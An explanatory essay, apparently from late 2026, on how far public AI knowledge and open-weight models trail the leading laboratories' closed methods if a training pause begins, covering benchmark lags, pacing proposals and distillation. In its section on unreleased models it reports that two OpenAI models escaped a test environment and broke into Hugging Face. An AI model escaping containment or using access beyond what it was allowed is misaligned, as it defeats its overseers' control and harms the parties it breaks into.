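# The gap between public AI knowledge and the secret methods of leading laboratories when a pause begins

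## What is public and what is secret when an AI pause begins

An AI pause is a halt or cap on training AI systems beyond a set level. A company can impose one on itself, several companies can agree to one, or governments can order one. Most proposals target the largest training runs, which only a few laboratories can afford. These laboratories are mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and several developers in China. They publish part of what they know about building AI and keep the rest secret. How much of what the best laboratories know could an outsider rebuild when a pause starts, and would that amount change during the pause?

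How much AI knowledge is public when a pause begins determines where a cheater starts, and therefore the breakout time, which is the time a party that breaks the pause would need to reach a forbidden level of AI. It also determines how much people would have to rediscover if the laboratories' knowledge disappeared, for example because the companies closed and their staff scattered.

The *public record* is everything about building advanced AI that anyone can obtain: papers, code, data, training logs and downloadable models. The *public floor* is the level of AI that a competent, well-equipped team could rebuild from the public record alone. The *closed frontier* is the best models and methods inside the leading laboratories, released or not.

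A "well-equipped" team is assumed to have the chips and money it needs, so the floor depends only on knowledge. The floor is an estimate of what such a team would manage to build. It can be lower than the best downloadable model, because a team can run a copy of a model that it could not have made. The floor can also rise during a pause, because a cap on training runs does not by itself stop papers, leaks or staff changing jobs.

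### How developers make a model, and what is left over

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn text into more text. Developers produce the weights in two main stages.

The first is pretraining. Staff choose an architecture (the layout of the network), collect and filter a very large body of text and code, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual score is the pretraining loss, which is the average of −ln *p* over the tokens in a sample of unseen text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gives the correct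 token a probability of one eighth has a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. If the probability is always one quarter, the loss falls to ln 4, or about 1.39. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is 8 in the first example and 4 in the second, so the loss is also called log-perplexity.

A pretrained model is good at continuing text but unreliable at nearly everything else. The most important later stage today is reinforcement learning (RL). The model makes many attempts at a task, such as fixing a bug or working out a sum. A grader, often a program that runs tests, scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually combine RL with other steps, such as training on example answers written by people, and call everything after pretraining "post-training".

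Pretraining and post-training have taken turns as the main source of progress, at least at OpenAI. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of its models going back several years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, interprets the figures to mean that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining, although almost three years separate them. On this reading, nearly all the gains from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training, and pretraining has improved a lot again, starting with GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, and OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen text is small. But if Mowshowitz is right, an outsider who knew everything about OpenAI's pretraining in 2025, and nothing else, would have missed most of what had made its models better.

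Pretraining leaves behind a first set of weights, the filtered data, the code for filtering and training, and logs of how the loss fell hour by hour, when hardware failed, and what the engineers changed when they restarted the run. RL leaves behind a second set of weights, a set of tasks with their graders, and logs of which attempts earned reward. The people who worked on each stage also remember what they tried and dropped, and what a run looks like shortly before it goes wrong.

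The recipe for a model is the full set of choices about data, architecture, algorithms and settings, and the order in which to apply them. Developers need the recipe to build an equally capable model, but running the existing one takes only its weights. Much of a recipe is recorded in code and data, which anyone with access can copy in an afternoon. The rest is knowledge that staff carry in their heads and take with them when they leave.

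### Grades of openness

How much of this reaches the public varies a great deal from one model to the next.

Olmo 3 is about as open as a model gets. In November 2025, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, published the model's weights, training data, code, logs and snapshots from the middle of training. A team with enough chips could repeat the whole training run. Models this open are considerably less capable than the strongest ones.

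GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and alter them. Developers of such models commonly publish a technical report on the architecture and the broad course of training, but they seldom release the data. People can still do a lot with the weights without knowing how the model was trained. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks these releases in its collection *Open-weight models*, ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber ability in October 2026. Its researchers also used the model to develop working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that had been published but not yet shipped to users.

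GPT-6.2 is a closed model. OpenAI's customers pay to send it text and get text back, but the company keeps the weights, the data and nearly all of the training recipe secret. When a closed model is on sale, rivals can still see that its level of capability is possible. They can also collect its answers and train their own models on them, a practice called distillation.

Laboratories also have models that no customer can use. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data. One of the two was unreleased. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI described it as an "internal-only research prototype" that it had never meant to release, and said it had since deactivated and encrypted the model. Outsiders learned of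 this model because of the break-in, and such incidents are not a reliable source of information about unreleased models.

Laboratories sometimes volunteer facts about such models. OpenAI's November figures include a loss for an internal model beyond GPT-6.2, and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that publishing the series "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". He is right, and the concern is reasonable, but a competitor learns from the loss how well the model predicts text and very little about how to train one that does as well.

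### Ability, method and release

People who say that public AI is "a few months behind" are usually comparing the abilities of the best downloadable models with those of the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI put this ability gap at four months on average. There is also a method gap, which consists of the recipes that the laboratories know and outsiders do not, and a release gap, which consists of what the laboratories have built but not shown. Published estimates of the ability gap leave out the release gap because outside testers can score only the models they can access.

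An invented case shows how much these gaps can differ in size. A laboratory called Alder sells a model that scores 100 on some test, and the last 40 points came from a new kind of RL that Birch, an open group, has never seen. Birch could reach only 60 by its own methods, but it buys a great many of Alder's answers, trains on them, and posts a model that scores 96. The gap in ability is now four points, and a newspaper might well report that open AI has caught up. Then a pause begins and Alder takes its service offline. Birch still has its model, but the gap in method is large, because Birch does not know how to get to 110, or even how to get from 60 to 96 again without Alder's answers. If Alder had also finished a model that scores 130 and told nobody, there would be a release gap of 30 points that appears in no ranking.

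A gap in models can also exist without a gap in methods. Suppose that Alder publishes its whole recipe, but Birch owns only a hundredth as many chips. Birch's models may stay far behind Alder's for years.

Which gap matters depends on the risk in question. Someone who wants to misuse AI as it exists on the first day of a pause needs only a capable model, which they can download, while someone who wants to train past the cap needs training methods and chips. The release gap determines how far the laboratories already are beyond what the public thinks of as "the frontier" when they stop. That gap may also be growing. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, warns that if a leading company automates its own research, its internal models could pull further and further ahead of those it offers to the public, concentrating power.

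### What a pause could mean, and who has agreed to one

No general pause is in force in December 2026, and the US administration has argued against one. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause on the grounds that China would not join.

The word "pause" covers different things. The strictest version with wide support is a 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely, and strong public support. More than 50,000 people had signed it by the time of CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 was milder. It called for a globally coordinated agreement to temporarily pause, or at least slow, new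 frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). A single company can also pause on its own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to stop training its models for a while, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

Since the summer, most of the discussion has been about "pacing", a term popularised by the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which was published on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Mowshowitz reprints the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and reports 1,224 signatories, all employees of frontier AI companies; the total later passed 1,300. They included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Pachocki. The letter asked the US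 government to support international work on the technical means and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

That request commits the signatories to nothing, and OpenAI and Anthropic could endorse it without changing any training run. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause" but want to be able to have one later. IFP found the word "pacing" vague enough to cover many policies. It proposed that pacing should mean deciding in advance which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks, setting thresholds, and giving any company that crosses one reasons to move chips and staff into safety work or into spreading existing AI. IFP adds that AI might still improve much faster under this scheme than it does now. The gap between the leading laboratories'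 methods and public knowledge could therefore keep growing.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, and he proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like that of employees; companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress; and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, since the other two depend on others. Amodei also wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, but he doubts that the industry should police itself and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race at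 the time.

The evaluators are to examine training pipelines as well as finished models, so a few more people will see how the leading laboratories train their models. Their job is to verify safety practices and report incidents, and it does not include publishing training recipes.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI). Trump signed it together with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. No Chinese company took part. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

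- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and sees to it that the company fixes problems

Press accounts differ on how strong the accord is. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes it as "mandating" the four layers, whereas Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, describes it as "urging" them and adds that the six companies already followed several of the practices. "Urging" fits better because the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei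 told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A company could fully comply with all four layers while training as fast as it liked and publishing nothing.

The closest thing to an actual pause came from Anthropic alone, on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". This is slightly at odds with Anthropic's request in June for a short coordinated pause on new frontier models, although that request was narrower. Anthropic nevertheless delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei had recommended 60 to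 90 days, according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

The mathematician Olle Häggström was not impressed by the new essay. He had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he corrected the lower speed to 85 km/h.

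Neither the delay nor the waiting period transfers any knowledge between the laboratories and the public. The delay postpones a training run, but Anthropic's researchers still have the recipe they had planned to use. The waiting period applies to a model that already exists, so outsiders may spend those 14 days unaware that the closed frontier has advanced.

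## How far open models trail closed ones in measured ability

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by four months. That figure is an average over five months of releases, and it depends on a lenient rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Other estimates range from two months to ten, partly because people define the gap differently and partly because they use different tests.

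### Months and points

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model on date *t*, and the model scores *s* on some test. Then

lag = *t* − (first date on which a closed model scored at least *s*)

The vertical gap compares scores on a single day instead:

gap on date *t* = (best closed score so far) − (best open score so far)

On a chart of scores over time, the lag is the horizontal distance between the open and closed curves, and the gap is the vertical distance. If the best closed score rises at a steady *r* points a year, the lag in years is the gap divided by *r*.

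Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched on 16 July 2026, scored 157.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many benchmarks, in results Epoch AI published in September. The first closed model to reach that level was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which was released on 5 March and scored 158.6. Kimi K3 trailed it by 133 days, or 4.4 months. The lag was 4.7 months if counted to 27 July, when Moonshot planned to release the weights. The best closed model in July, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5, about 5 points more than Kimi K3. Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a 5-point gain also takes a little over four months.

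On 15 July, the best open model was GLM-5.2, with 152.0 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025, so the lag was almost eight months. Kimi K3 cut it by three and a half months the next day. After such a release, the lag grows by one day every day until another open model sets a record. An average over a few months therefore depends heavily on which models were released and when.

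### How the index works

Single benchmarks wear out. Once every good model gets 95%, a test no longer separates them, and a hard new test gives nearly every old model a zero. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by fitting all the results at once. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(*a*(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The researchers had 1,324 scores, for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and used a program to search for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best reproduced them. Two models that never took the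 same test can then be compared, provided that other models took both tests or a chain of tests connecting them.

The formula doesn't determine the scale's zero point or unit, since adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves its results unchanged. Epoch sets both by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. It also refits the index as new results come in, which changes the scores of old models. For example, GPT-5.5 Pro's score rose from 159.4 in May to 161.7 in September.

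Ho and colleagues admit that ability is not a single number. They found that Anthropic's models scored higher than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and lower on GeoBench, which uses images. An open model can likewise be months behind closed models on one kind of task and level with them on another, and the index averages the two.

### Why four months and eight points disagree

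In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated open models' average lag behind closed ones since January 2023 at 3.5 months (rounded to three in its headline), with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3. The average gap in scores was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The intervals are wide partly because the gap varied so much. It closed in the summer of 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1-405B rated on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reopened that September with OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering.

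For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and found the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The lag averaged four months, and the score gap averaged 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11). The October estimate had averaged over score levels instead of days, so the rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models were falling further behind.

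At 14 points a year, an eight-point gap corresponds to a lag of 0.57 years, or nearly seven months, but Epoch's estimate was four months. Most of the difference comes from how Epoch defined "significantly better". Because ECI scores are uncertain, Epoch resampled its benchmark results many times and refitted the index each time. It counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples, even if it scored lower in all the others. When Epoch instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

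The remaining month or so needs no special explanation. The low end of the interval, 7 points, would take exactly six months at 14 points a year. Dividing a gap by an average rate is also only approximate over five months, because the frontier climbs in jumps. In addition, the rate comes from a later version of the index.

Six months is the fairer summary of Epoch's data because someone planning a pause wants to know how far behind the open model probably is. The 5% rule is suited to testing whether anyone can rule out that the open model has caught up.

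The number of months a gap in points represents also depends on how fast the frontier is rising. Before reasoning models arrived, the frontier rose by only 6 points a year, so a 7-point gap would have equaled 14 months of progress. At the recent rate, the same gap equals 6 months. If closed models start improving faster again, the gap in ability will widen even if the lag in months stays constant.

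### Counting level by level

Independent researchers used a different definition in the spring of 2026. They divided the scores on each of 17 benchmarks into levels, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between a closed model first crossing a level and an open model crossing it. They then assigned the result to the open model's release date. This makes the measure backward-looking, because it shows how long open models took to reach the levels they have just reached and leaves out levels that no open model has reached yet.

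A model that passes several levels at once closes some old gaps along with the newest one, so this method tends to give longer times than the model's own lag. Using Epoch's September scores, it gives the following results for Kimi K3, which beat the previous open record by more than 5 points.

| ECI level | First closed model to reach it | Date | Months until Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 153 | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 7.9 |
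| 155 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 7.1 |
| 156 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 5.3 |
| 157 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 4.4 |

The four lags average 6.2 months, which is how long the public had to wait for a typical level of ability. Kimi K3's own lag is shorter, so the best public ability was 4.4 months old when it arrived.

Over about 110 such crossings, the researchers found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions are not freely available. Both gaps were smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and both have grown since.

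In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis see the opposite trend, and conclude that the time open models take to catch up halves with each era of language models. They divide the history of these models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic), choose benchmarks typical of each, and measure how long open models took to match the era's first leading closed model. For reasoning, an updated R1 matched o1-preview, from September 2024, after 8.5 months. For agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

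This trend has only three data points, and the analysts picked the eras and models by hand. It also measures how long open models take to match a fixed closed model, while newer closed models keep improving. When Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in April 2026, OpenAI had been selling GPT-5.4 Pro, which is more than 8 ECI points above Opus 4.5, for six weeks. The time to match a fixed model also depends on the test. On WeirdML, a benchmark of deliberately unusual machine-learning problems, open models had not caught up with o1 after 11 months, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025).

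### Familiar tests and unfamiliar ones

The difference between public and private test results is clearest for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026. By DeepSeek's published results, it was about as capable as closed models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own tests and placed the model about eight months behind, level with GPT-5.

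CAISI committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. On GPQA-Diamond, a well-known public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite command-line programs in another language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that only a few outsiders have seen, they scored 46% and 79%. CAISI combined all the results on one scale, using a simpler version of the formula behind the ECI. On that scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times DeepSeek's.

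Epoch's later scores show a lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro similar to the one CAISI found. The model scored 149.2 points, a level that GPT-5 had passed eight and a half months earlier. But Kimi K2.6, released the same week, scored 151.0 points and lagged by only five months. Some of the apparent conflict between Epoch's estimate of four months and CAISI's of eight arises because they measured different open models.

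Open models lag further behind on private tests than on public ones, partly because public benchmark questions leak. The questions spread across the internet and get into training data unless developers filter them out, and a model can then recall an answer it could not have worked out. Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark without seeing any of its questions, by building practice tasks that closely resemble it and running reinforcement learning on them until the score goes up.

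Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, presumes that the leading Chinese laboratories focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do, because they want to be seen as close behind the best closed models. He says the market for training material makes this possible, since a few American laboratories pay very high prices for new environments and datasets, and the companies following them buy the same material later at a steep discount. Lambert expects open developers to keep up wherever somebody can build an environment that mirrors a popular test, but to struggle in fields such as accounting, law and health care, where the data is more private and the work is harder to grade.

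Leaks and tuning inflate public scores, but public tests also miss a real weakness of open models on unfamiliar tasks. Lambert notices this weakness when he uses open models, which handle long inputs less well and need restarting more often during agentic work. Closed laboratories probably benefit from having more paying customers and seeing a wider range of real problems. Original research during a pause would consist mostly of unfamiliar tasks, so the lag on private tests is the better guide to how useful a downloaded model would be for it.

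Governments have tested cyber ability more carefully than any other. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute compared the open-weight model GLM-5.2 with older closed models in two settings. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

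So the lag had shortened, at least against closed models released up to February. Two closed models from April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps the institute had ever recorded. The institute warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps, and by October they had not fully done so. On Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 scored at the level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier.

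### Reasons to think open models are closer

Several of the biases in private testing make open models look worse than they are. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores without anyone noticing. Testers also usually evaluate more closed models than open ones. The first model to reach a given score tends to have been a little lucky, so closed models have more chances to get there early. A few private benchmarks are also not fully private. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and this may have helped closed models reach some scores sooner. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models it tested, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

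There is also direct evidence that open models match closed ones on some work. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that when Kimi K3 came out, it beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's ranking for building the visible parts of websites. In the broader text ranking, it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. Cloutier and colleagues also gave Kimi K3 a higher combined score than Fable 5. They still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better software around it, which is separate from the model's ability.

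Lambert is sceptical of the benchmarks, but he calls it naive to attribute the Chinese models' position to overfitting alone. He points to many obscure tests on which open models do unexpectedly well.

The July results for Kimi K3 limit this argument. A week after the Arena rankings appeared, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported results on 41 real vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The strongest closed models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of their own choosing, in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it in none. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The same model was thus ahead of the best closed models at web design, four or five months behind on the ECI,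 and well behind at breaking into computers.

The biases in private tests could plausibly account for a month or two of the 8-to-10-month gap, but they are unlikely to explain a score of zero against 20. Distillation helps explain why open models do best on tasks where closed models' answers are easy to collect.

### The lag at the start of December 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October. It kept the base of Kimi K3 and added much more reinforcement learning, according to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which averages ten evaluations. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. No model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had ever ranked so well against the frontier. Franzen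 (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot had promised the weights by 4 November. Anyone can now download them from Hugging Face.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's lead over most closed models did not last. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the same index. The gap in scores had roughly quadrupled in six weeks, though Kimi itself had not changed.

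Kimi's lag is measured from the first closed model to reach its level, so the new closed models above that level did not change it. EconoTimes reports that, on a separate index, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days. If those days end with Kimi's launch, the closed model came out in late July, and that level of ability was almost four and a half months old by 5 December.

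Kimi K3.1 Pro is a poor model for measuring how far open models trail in cyber ability. Maier reports that Moonshot measured its skill at writing working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights, so any lag would partly reflect Moonshot's caution. GLM-5.3, which trails closed models by 6 to 7 months, remains the better model to use. Open models also trailed by about seven months on Epoch's September test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, a task few developers are likely to have trained for.

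If a pause began now, the best single estimate of the lag in ability would be six to seven months. This fits the two most recent estimates on specialised tasks and is close to the result from Epoch's May data without the 5% rule. Four or five months is reasonable for the coding and question-answering that public benchmarks cover well, and eight or more for work unlike any benchmark. These figures exclude the release gap.

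The lag figure also applies only to the first day of the pause. If closed models stopped improving, the measured lag would still grow by a day each day until a better open model appeared, even though closed models had not extended their lead. After the first day, the vertical gap in scores would be the more useful measure. That gap is large in December 2026 because the pause would begin just after two major closed releases. Had the pause begun in the last week of October, the same open model would have been 3 points behind on the Intelligence Index.

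## Why an open model does not reveal how to build its equal

Anyone with enough storage can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the download lacks most of what Moonshot would need to train the model again. The six-to-seven-month lag in ability therefore applies only to models outsiders can run, and models they could build themselves from public knowledge would be further behind.

### What the weights contain

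An open-weight release includes a configuration file and enough code to run the model. From these an engineer can read off the architecture exactly, including the number and size of the layers, and can see how the model splits text into tokens. The rest of the recipe is much harder to recover, because training adds up a long series of small changes:

final weights = starting weights + change 1 + change 2 + … + change *T*

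Each training step changes the weights in a way that depends on the batch of text or scored attempts, the settings and the current weights. The file holds only the sum of these changes. Countless different series of changes could have the same sum, so nobody can work backwards from it to the data mix, the order of training or the design of the rewards. Researchers can get some models to recite passages of their training text, but these scattered passages do not reveal how much code the developer used or which documents it filtered out.

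A model's weights contain no record of the developer's failed experiments, which are a large part of what the developer pays for. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. A team that copied the architecture of one of their models would have to repeat many of those experiments.

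Developers could publish what the weights leave out, but most publish little of it. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored the official documents for 41 model releases on 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. Open-weight releases met 5.2 criteria on average, and fully open ones met 16.1. Part of that difference comes from the classification, since the researchers counted releases as fully open if their developers had shared substantial code and data. Of the 27 open-weight releases, 23 included the size of the training data, but none included the training code, a breakdown of the data by subject area, or enough information to reproduce the data. The audit did not cover post-training, so it does not measure how much developers disclose about their rewards.

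### How distillation works

A developer without the recipe can still copy some of its results. It gathers prompts, such as maths problems or bug reports, and sends them to a stronger model, the teacher. It saves the answers, along with the reasoning behind them when available, and discards any that fail a check. Then it trains its own model, the student, to predict the saved text one token at a time, as in pretraining.

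In the original technique, from 2015, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. For one position in the text, the student's loss was

−Σ *q*(*v*) ln *p*(*v*)

where *q*(*v*) is the probability the teacher gives to token *v*, *p*(*v*) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Customers of a closed model normally see only the token the teacher chose, so the loss shrinks to −ln *p* for that token. This contains less information per token, but it works. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, according to a Reuters investigation in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

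Distillation lets a developer skip the search for a method. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts. With RL alone, it needs about 1,000 attempts before the grader has one success to reward, and its developers need suitable problems, a reliable grader and settings that keep the run stable. With distillation, a teacher model that can already solve such problems writes out solutions, and the student model can learn from every token. The student's developers get the behaviour without seeing the grader or settings that produced it.

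### How much distillation saves

The best public example comes from DeepSeek, which used its reasoning model R1 to train several sizes of Qwen2.5. Epoch AI compared their scores on AIME (competition maths), MATH (mostly easier maths) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
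| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 is larger than the column of active parameters suggests. It uses 37 billion parameters for any one token but has 671 billion in total, so the 32B student came within ten points of a model about twenty times its size. The smallest student kept most of R1's ability on MATH but lost most of it on AIME.

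DeepSeek did this with about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, for a total of about 4 billion tokens. It trained the students on written text, not on R1's full probabilities as an Epoch footnote says, so the result is more relevant to outsiders who can only buy answers.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) compares the 32B student with Alibaba's own finished version of Qwen2.5 32B. The student scored much higher on the 2024 AIME (70% against 16%) and higher on GPQA (62% against 45%). But it scored lower on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions (24% against 37%), and far lower on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat (26% against 82%). R1's answers had taught the student to reason through problems, but they were a poor substitute for the rest of Alibaba's post-training.

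Epoch's estimate of how much computing power distillation saves depends heavily on the test. Ordinary models needed several times as much pretraining compute to match the distilled models' GPQA scores, and orders of magnitude more to match their MATH scores. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that the saving for broad ability is several-fold. One piece of evidence is that Olmo 3 rivalled similar-sized open models after training on a sixth as many tokens, though distillation was only part of its method. Another is that OpenAI's "mini" models do only slightly worse on many tests than the models they learned from, though Epoch thinks they may have several times fewer parameters. These savings in data and parameters don't convert neatly into savings in computing power. Epoch also warns that distilled models may be unusually well tuned to benchmarks, and doubts that a student a hundred times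 smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities.

### The dispute over Chinese models

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic concluded that the rapid advances of such laboratories depend "in significant part" on abilities they extract from American models.

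In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the accused companies in their joint advisory on *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They called distillation the "critical core" of all six companies' model development. China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and said that American companies distill models too, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

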